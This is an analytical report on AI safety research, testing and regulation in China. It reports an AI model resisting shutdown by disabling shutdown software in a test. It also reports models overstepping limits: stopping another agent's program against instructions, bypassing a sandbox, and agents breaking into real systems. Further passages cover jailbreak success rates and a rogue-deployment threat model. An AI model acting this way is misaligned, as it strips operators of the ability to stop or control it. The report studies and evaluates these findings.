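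HRIC (2026), a human rights group that monitors China, cites research showing that the technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A company that follows those standards will spend part of its safety budget on meeting the political requirements, regardless of which risks its engineers worry about.

The work overlaps on cyberattacks. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The code needed no changes to do real harm in 9.5 per cent of the outputs. The London signatories warned about this kind of misuse five months later, and American companies run similar tests.

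Biological weapons have received less official attention in China. CAICT's November report did not discuss them. A government white paper on arms control published the same week called for human control of AI weapons and warned about AI's use with dual-use chemicals. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI, although Chinese officials have raised biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. Chinese experts were aware of the subject, as the Shanghai laboratory's tests and Zhang Ya-Qin's statements show. Zhang said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction had risen from low to medium. By September 2026 the regulator had raised the subject too, according to *AI Safety in China*.

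Chinese and American specialists also tend to examine different things. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese rules apply to the service people use, including the filters and monitors around a model. American safety researchers more often ask what the most dangerous users could do with the model alone. A well-guarded chatbot built on a dangerous open-weight model could pass the first inspection and fail the second. Both inspections are useful, but only the second is much help in judging the risks after somebody downloads the model.

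### Roots, rules, chips or careers?

Peking University and Fudan test for deception and self-replication, though their staff are mostly established academics with few ties to effective altruism. A group's origins therefore don't explain whether it studies catastrophe. Cognitive Revolution argues that Western nonprofits with a single wealthy patron could pursue unpopular ideas for a decade. China has almost no such nonprofits, so the same subjects reached its universities later, when they were easier to publish.

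Career incentives explain much of this convergence. Chinese professors need to publish papers that international reviewers will accept, and in the 2020s reviewers became interested in deception, jailbreaks and the inner workings of language models. Professors can study these topics without adopting the habits of the Western safety community. One professor who had published widely on AI safety told the podcast's host that his colleagues did not exchange estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did. He had not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed forecast of rapid AI progress, and considered it "too political".

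That is one professor's answer, but many other Chinese people have come across the forecast. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found discussions of it with nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and a state media outlet covered it.

Companies have reasons to test other than publication, so publication incentives can't explain what they test. Graylin and colleagues report that several Chinese developers told the analyst Alvin Wang Graylin in Shanghai that American export controls leave them short of computing power for evaluation, and that a laboratory short of chips will cut corners. The argument is plausible because testing an agent on long tasks takes a lot of computing power, but the developers making it also want the controls lifted.

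Access to compute better explains how much a company tests than what it tests. Checking thousands of answers for forbidden political content also uses chips. A plentiful supply of chips does not guarantee strong safeguards either. The podcast's host, drawing on Concordia AI's monitoring project and on tests by FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to trick into misbehaving. Google's and xAI's models are easier to trick, although neither company is short of chips, and Chinese models are easier still. He thinks that most of the gap between American and Chinese models would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, so its high ranking deserves some caution, although neither of his sources depends on Anthropic.

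Regulation best explains company behaviour. Sheehan and Singer found that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules up to late 2025. Chinese companies also test content more reliably than anything else. Chinese law requires much less of them on frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that it does not require regular red teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. According to Concordia AI, the six priorities for new standards that TC260 listed in April 2026 included agents, data protection and services that imitate people. None was specifically about catastrophic risk, though work on agents may help with it.

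The European case supports the same conclusion. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter has to assess loss of control, largely regardless of its own view of the risk and even if nobody on its staff has heard of effective altruism.

The rules themselves, however, reflect earlier concerns and practices. Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who had both already worried about loss of control, helped draft the European chapter. China's content rules grew out of the Communist Party's long practice of managing information. Origins therefore have the most influence when a small group is deciding what a law or standard will cover. After that, companies with very different histories do similar work if they face the same rules.

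Recent events have also changed priorities faster than any of these explanations would predict. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, joined the internet regulator in warning about frontier models, and said American ones such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Chinese regulators had the same roots and much the same rules as a year earlier, but they had since seen AI agents break into real systems.

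Chinese companies that offer their most advanced models in Europe could provide a fairly clean test, because their founders, staff and chip supply would be the same in both markets while the rules would differ. If they assessed loss of control for European regulators but published nothing similar at home, regulation would be the better explanation. If they published the same assessments in both places, company habits would probably matter more than the law.

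## Can safety groups close to the state restrain developers?

Several of China's leading AI safety scholars advise the government, and most work for state-funded institutions. Supporters of this arrangement think it gives the scholars more power over developers than outside critics would have. Sceptics reply that without independent funding, newspapers and courts, the scholars cannot contradict officials or a company that officials favour.

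The two sides define power differently. Developers' actions are better evidence of it than how often scholars meet officials or how bluntly they speak, because an adviser may persuade a minister in private without leaving any record, and public criticism of a company may change nothing.

### The value and price of access

The argument for seeking access to the Chinese state is that it has broad power over developers, so a scholar who changes one of its rules affects all of them at once. According to ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan has discussed how experts shaped amendments to the 2023 rules on generative AI. But the final version was looser than the draft, so expert advice may have helped developers more than it restrained them.

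Scholars at state institutions can also argue publicly that the state's powers are too weak. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an essay that called China's AI rules fragmented and poorly implemented. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that he wants the State Council to have legal authority to temporarily suspend work on a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. One of his reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

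The sceptics focus on cases where officials don't want the advice. A Chinese scholar who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can write to an official, but has little hope of suing the developer or of finding a newspaper that would pursue the story against the party's wishes. If the state held back a DeepSeek model, it would also be holding back its own investment. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports a funding round of 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) at DeepSeek, with the Chinese government among the investors.

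Officials may also settle for political compliance. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that this makes up a substantial part of the internet regulator's tests for AI models.

### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

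None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers, which described compliance elsewhere as patchy. Around the same time, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety policies. METR's comparison of such policies included none from China.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed *anquan* commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of the state think tank CAICT. The text closely followed the Seoul commitments. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies renewed them under the name of CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the second time.

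The commitments have given Chinese companies some credit abroad. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) notes that the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* highlights them. But they are voluntary, and in 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own to check whether companies kept them. If access to the state worked as its supporters hope, promises made through a ministry's own think tank should show results. So far, companies have signed the commitments more reliably than they have published policies.

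Z.AI has since done more than most. Its staff contributed to Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models in 2026, but the framework doesn't bind Z.AI unless the company adopts it. In August, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) ranked Z.AI's large investment in interpretability research and its staged release of GLM-5.3 among the most significant steps that any Chinese developer had taken on frontier safety.

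### What CAICT's testers publish

CAICT has tested coding models from some of the same companies. Its results, released in July 2025, covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

Those ratings are less flattering than one might expect from a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry. When testers used advanced prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. When testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time. CAICT warned that such models could allow large cyberattacks to run without people.

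ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of the results it reported. For example, CAICT said that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful answers at triple the usual rate when testers tried to provoke them. It didn't name the model, so customers couldn't avoid it and its developer had little reason to feel embarrassed.

CAICT doesn't always protect companies in this way. The same report named DeepSeek's R1 when it described a fault that Peking University researchers had found. A short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or strings of random characters, could make the model reason endlessly.

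For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. This gives developers with good models a reason to take part, but those that expect a high-risk rating can stay away, so the scheme is a poor way to restrain the companies that most need it.

### How Concordia AI's monitoring platform works

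Concordia AI chooses which models to test on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, so developers cannot avoid testing by declining to register. The platform began in late 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that developers' own reports aren't standardised or independently verified, and that occasional outside tests don't show how risks change over time. Concordia AI therefore tests successive models and publishes risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

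A model's risk depends on both its dangerous abilities and the safeguards that limit them. Suppose an index multiplied a score for dangerous ability by the share of safety tests the model fails. The formula and the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Dangerous ability | Safety tests failed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| New model with better safeguards | 60 | 30% | 18 |
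| New model with unchanged safeguards | 60 | 50% | 30 |

The second model has better safeguards than the first but is riskier, because its abilities have grown faster. A rising index means that safety work hasn't kept up with abilities, which can happen even when a developer hasn't neglected safety.

In the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, the indices had risen sharply over the previous year in all four domains. By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, *AI Safety in China* announced that the indices had risen severalfold. Version 2.0 of the platform had launched on 19 July, so some of that rise could come from a change in the tests, unless Concordia AI also rescored the older models with the new version.

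The split fits developers' incentives. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison embarrasses its maker at once, and companies in every country have trained their models to refuse such requests. Developers have had less reason to work on loss of control, because few customers check whether an agent would resist shutdown. The platform also covers American developers, so the weakness of Chinese scholars can't be the only reason for the stagnation on loss of control.

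Concordia AI's platform counts against the idea that critics in China must keep quiet about danger. It publishes results on Chinese and foreign developers together, and two state-run outlets, the *People's Daily* and a newspaper owned by the Xinhua news agency, have covered it.

### Two outside tests of DeepSeek

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, went further in autumn 2026 by publishing a detailed assessment of a single Chinese model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October. Fangcun used the interface open to any customer and took no money, free computing power or private access from DeepSeek.

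The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including scenarios that tested for blackmail. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent, so operators can prevent most of this behaviour if they think to include that instruction. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction to leave that agent alone. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

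State media covered these findings. The party-run *Global Times* interviewed Fangcun's leaders for *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* and mentioned the model's tendency to put its task before its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, took care to add that large models in general had these faults, not just DeepSeek's. A sceptic could read this as an attempt to avoid trouble with a national champion, but Li could also be right, since the Shanghai laboratory had seen agents on American models get around similar limits.

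In November DeepSeek itself paid for an outside test. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee beforehand so that it wouldn't depend on the outcome. These are sensible protections when a tester's client is the company being tested, but they don't remove the tester's wish to be hired again.

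DeepSeek had not signed the industry's renewed promises 16 months earlier, so whether a company signs a pledge is a poor guide to what it will do later. DeepSeek may have commissioned the test partly for reasons outside China, since "systemic risk" is the EU's term.

If 0813 marks a release on 13 August, as 1017 marks one on 17 October, Concordia AI published its assessment more than three months after the model came out, too late to delay the release. Such a report can still improve the next model and warn customers about this one.

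### ByteDance and Moonshot

In October ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment and "preparedness", meaning readiness for dangers from more advanced models. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department took over ByteDance's Responsible AI team and some staff who work on chat models. Its work ranges from writing rules for model behaviour to guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese developers had mostly left safety to company-wide compliance staff, and Seed is reportedly the first leading Chinese laboratory with a separate safety department.

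ByteDance began hiring ten AI safety researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the company promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models, and outside checks through academic and institutional partners. The computing power matters more, because a safety team without it can test only a fraction of what a model might do.

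The new department has the same strength and weakness as a scholar who advises the government. Yan can take a problem straight to the head of the laboratory, who also wants to release competitive models and can overrule him. People at Seed reportedly believe safety determines whether customers can use a model on a large scale, which gives ByteDance a good reason to fix faults that customers would notice.

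Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, gave up some cyber capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, by removing cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

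The restraint is real but modest. The model still beat its predecessor at hacking, and nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores. Moonshot had several possible motives. Its older model, Kimi K3, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute that summer. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. Safety scholars may have influenced the proposal, but Moonshot could have been responding to the proposed rules rather than to the scholars' research.

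The ByteDance case has a similar gap. ByteDance's head of research signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing in March 2024, two and a half years before the department opened. In that time, models became much more capable, agents broke into real systems, and regulators began to worry about loss of control. Any of these changes could explain the decision to open the department.

### Who pays for safety research

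Much Chinese safety research began without dedicated money. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (January 2024) called funding a weak spot, citing Concordia AI's finding that the state had yet to make a major investment in AI safety. A new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI had opened a month earlier. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong, estimated that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't find enough funding. He said many colleagues relied on their own motivation and spare time.

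Prominent people were asking for far more. Lee Kai-Fu, the former president of Google China, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin wanted a tenth of capital to go to safety work.

The largest recent sums come from companies. Inferential Gap describes Z.AI's interpretability programme as a "billion-dollar" bet. If that is right, the sum is about what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026, although Z.AI could spread it over several years. Interpretability also helps a developer learn why a model makes mistakes, so part of the money would pay for better products. ByteDance's ten posts are few for a company of its size.

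Concordia AI offers consulting, so clients such as DeepSeek can pay for some of its work. State-funded universities still pay most professors, and private donors are scarce. Growing company funding should produce more research, but it won't make researchers much more independent. A researcher employed by a developer can find a dangerous flaw before anyone else does, but may then need the developer's permission to publish it.

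### American groups depend on others too

In the United States, many safety groups depend on a private funder, Coefficient Giving. It provided most of the donations that Manifund counted for 2025, so its staff can decide whether many of these groups survive. The donors' ties to the AI industry are also disputed, for example in AI Frontiers' *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

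American testers also need developers' consent for their most informative work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR published this alarming conclusion even though any of the four companies could have refused to take part and could refuse next time. Fangcun needed nobody's permission for its tests, but it had only the access that a paying customer has.

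American critics have also been unable to make a developer keep its word. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute was free to criticize Anthropic but could not enforce the pledge, just as nobody in China could make the Seoul signatories publish their policies.

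The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies, found weak oversight across the industry, not just in China. The December 2025 edition reported that tests covered too few risks and that outside reviews were "far from independent", although it noted that Z.AI and xAI had both shared more information than before.

American critics have an advantage when persuasion fails. According to headlines in the News International, eight states have sued OpenAI over the mental health and safety of young users, and the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents and harm to consumers. Lawsuits and subpoenas can force a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private. Chinese regulators can demand documents too, but the public is less likely to see them, and critics have less chance of forcing the regulators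 to act.

Critics in China and the United States cannot order a developer to stop. An essay on AI Frontiers in November 2026 proposed giving the American government a "pause button", similar to the power Zhou wants the State Council to have. If both governments acquired that power, Chinese scholars would probably find it easier to ask for its use, and American scholars would find it easier to complain if their government didn't use it.

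### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would be a Chinese developer delaying an important model on safety grounds, if outsiders could tell why. The model would have to be ready, so that a chip shortage couldn't explain the delay, and the company would have to lose customers by waiting. The reason would have to be a danger such as loss of control, because nobody doubts that officials can delay a chatbot over political content. Records would also need to show that scholars or testers had asked for the delay before a regulator or a foreign customer did. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 comes closest so far, but it would support the access argument only if advice from safety groups had changed the company's plans.

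The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be a case in which a Chinese tester placed a model in the Shanghai framework's red zone, the developer released it on schedule, and the tester then withdrew its report or stopped testing that company.

Officials could also delay a model quietly, and outsiders would see only a late release. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that access to officials doesn't work. But supporters can't rely on secret successes forever, because without any visible evidence, outsiders can't tell whether those successes happened.

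Fangcun could run a smaller test much sooner. It could publish half of its shutdown scenarios, keep the rest private, and test DeepSeek's next model on both halves. If the model improved only on the published scenarios, DeepSeek would have responded to public criticism, but perhaps by training the model to pass the test. If it improved equally on both, that would be better for users, but the cause could be DeepSeek's ordinary safety work rather than Fangcun's criticism. If it improved on neither, Fangcun would have shown that it can contradict a Chinese developer in public but cannot restrain it.

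## Do they accept open release and a slower frontier?

When a tester such as Fangcun finds a fault in an open-weight model, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights is therefore one of the few safety decisions that no later test or law can reverse. Chinese institutions have mostly favoured open release, though in 2026 developers and officials began to make exceptions for hacking ability. These institutions have been more willing to stop work that poses a particular danger than to slow AI development in general.

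### The case for open weights

Much of the case made in China for open release is economic. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders think this shortage has left the country about two years behind the United States. Open models win users abroad despite that gap, and they give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Company leaders told Graylin and colleagues that their reasons were commercial. Chinese customers pay little for text services, so growth depends on foreign customers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, offers five explanations that could all be true. The first and simplest is that Chinese models cost far less to train, so giving them away is a smaller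 sacrifice than it appears.

Others defend openness for reasons more closely related to safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that open weights let start-ups, teachers and governments use tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers stress-test the models. Some of the best safety research depends on this access. For example, Aziz and colleagues needed the models' weights to measure and strengthen the weak refusal signal in Yoruba and Swahili.

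Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses in India can run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on their own computers, adapt them and keep control of their data and costs. A downloaded model also keeps working if an American supplier raises its prices or a government imposes sanctions. But a firm that relies on Chinese models still depends on a Chinese company to publish the next one.

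Fortune's commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) goes further, proposing that the United States and China treat civilian AI as a global public good while each keeps its own national security programme. Sharing is meant to weaken the idea of an arms race, but it might have the opposite effect, since a company whose rivals give away similar models has to keep improving its own to have something to sell.

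### What a developer cannot take back

Nobody can withdraw an openly released model, which benefits both hospitals and criminals. Safety training offers limited protection once users can retrain the model. A company that keeps its model closed can block a dangerous use the day after discovering it.

Transformer also criticizes developers for judging their own releases by internal rules that can change, with no outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published capable models without presenting evaluations comparable to another developer's. They may have judged correctly that their models were safe, but users had to trust that judgment.

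The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. That is a fair inference about their decision, but it doesn't show how thoroughly they examined the models. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot released it in July 2026, according to *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast on whether open models are global public goods from CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua.

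Chinese experts were openly debating the danger by the autumn. On 30 September Concordia AI published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits, and asked in the headline whether it was safe to open-source the country's best models. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

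Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a compromise they call tiered governance. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. The last tier would work only if developers kept those models' weights private within China too, since any weights published there would soon be copied abroad.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

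Z.ai tried a different compromise in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company wanted to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards first. Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

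| Test, as reported by Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.AI published them. If they are right, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

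Z.AI gave selected partners access first and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. It also added filters for risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing open weights.

The delay lets defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have it. Z.AI also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. But two weeks is short for a hospital or a water company that updates its software a few times a year. Z.AI can also check users only on a service it runs, since people who have the weights don't have to ask for access.

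*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that it could find and exploit real software flaws and that users could weaken its safeguards. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. However, other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's claim, but they could not check a similar claim by Z.AI about Mythos.

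Z.AI replies that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software also need strong defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. It has a good example from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Hugging Face used Z.AI's earlier model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself. One case can't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, which depends partly on how quickly defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find.

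### The American security argument

American critics often combine several worries about Chinese open models. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports fears that Silicon Valley will become dependent on cheap Chinese AI, and accusations that Chinese developers copied American models. Washington has threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, and Beijing has promised to retaliate.

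One worry is that users' data will end up in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says this depends on "who owns and operates" the server. An American bank that uses DeepSeek's online service has to send DeepSeek its data, but a bank that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines doesn't.

Misuse is harder to dismiss. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is a reason to worry about capable open weights from any country, because hackers could use an equally capable American model in the same way. Banning only Chinese models would therefore do little against this danger.

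### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the bans include AI tools that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents for such settings and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Exporters of certain tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

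So would exporters of a large model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the tests and compares them with existing models:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it. No released Chinese model was known to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the proposed limit but twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.
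- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety.

The last test makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology than as a safety rule, because a company could need a licence for a model that ranks among the world's safest. The ministries' stated reasons include safety and national security. Charles Li of TeamT5, a group that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capability as a strategic asset.

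A separate rule covers models trained on "important data", which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that a model is exempt if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and it meets other conditions.

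How a controlled model reaches foreigners also matters. The table follows the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |
| Online access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on model technology |
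| New open-source release | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence, apart from lightweight versions on users' devices |

Under these terms, a company would face closer scrutiny for installing a powerful model at one foreign bank than for publishing its weights openly. An automatic licence would give officials a record of each open release, but no time to test the model before release. The final rules could still change this.

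The ministry also promised to ease exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that are building their own AI capacity. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, which are reportedly members, might therefore keep access to models that China restricts elsewhere. Countries that want independence would still rely on Chinese officials for that access.

One requirement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, including by licensing weights. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account's 22 October report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases. Concordia AI's headline described the proposal as "not the end of open weight". Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing that it could cut off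 supply but is not doing so yet.

Companies were becoming more cautious anyway. In November Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. In July laboratory leaders had told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision and that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Ding and Anderson connect the later changes to the export proposal, but Alibaba could also have had business reasons.

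ChinaTalk points out the opposite risk. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the controls as a proposal. The controls would affect more models over time, since Alibaba plans to build models with five to ten trillion parameters.

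### Calls to pace the frontier

Even a closed model can escape its operators or help an attacker, so some people want developers to slow the frontier. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. That commitment is useful, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the second step would be, because a company can admit evaluators and still train new models as fast as before.

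Chinese officials still promise equal emphasis on development and safety, and the Foreign Ministry repeated that promise in the same month as the essay. A government can require tests and limits and still keep that promise, but it would be hard to keep while slowing AI development in general.

Chinese scientists have gone further than the officials. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the London statement, which called for thresholds that delay a model's release, and the legal scholar Zhou Hui had proposed letting the state suspend work on a particular technology. Both proposals would have developers stop for a specific danger but otherwise let them continue at full speed.

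The main European proposals are also conditional. A year before the essay, CeSIA and The Future Society began campaigning for red lines that would forbid certain capabilities or uses. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are to add safeguards when a model's risk is too high. Many European rights advocates already distrust AI companies' talk of superintelligence, and they could see a chief executive's call for restraint as more of that talk.

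### Who gains from slowing down?

A slowdown may benefit whoever is ahead. Chinese developers have particular reason to suspect this because American export controls already limit their access to chips. Several told Graylin and colleagues that the US government would ease the chip shortage if it really prioritized safety.

Whether the suspicion is right depends on the kind of slowdown. In a made-up example, a leading company scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower scores 80, and each normally gains 20 points a year.

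| Rule for one year | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Both stop | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Only the leader stops | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Nobody may pass 110 without proof of safety | 110 | 100 | 10 |

In a general pause, the leading company keeps its advantage and can go on selling the better product. A limit at a fixed level of capability lets the follower catch up, because the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait. Chinese companies therefore have less reason to fear the thresholds in the London statement than a general pause.

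The example leaves out some things that matter in practice. Followers often learn from a leader's published work, so they might slow down too if the leader stopped. The leader might also use the pause to improve its models in secret, or find it easier to prove them safe because it has more chips for testing. A follower could reasonably insist on verification before accepting any limit.

Amodei's supporters can reply that a self-interested leader would not invite outside evaluators in or risk slowing down alone. But in February Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, which weakens that reply. The other side's motives are mixed too, because a company that is behind can use open release to win customers from the leader. Neither side's motives show whether the danger is real. Tests of the models are better evidence, and so is a company's willingness to accept a rule that costs it money.

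### The official China–US dialogue

A slowdown observed by both China and the United States would need their governments to agree. The two countries launched an official AI dialogue in May 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month. Fortune said the dialogue was meant to create guardrails against criminals and other non-state groups that might misuse advanced AI. Concordia AI reported that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic.

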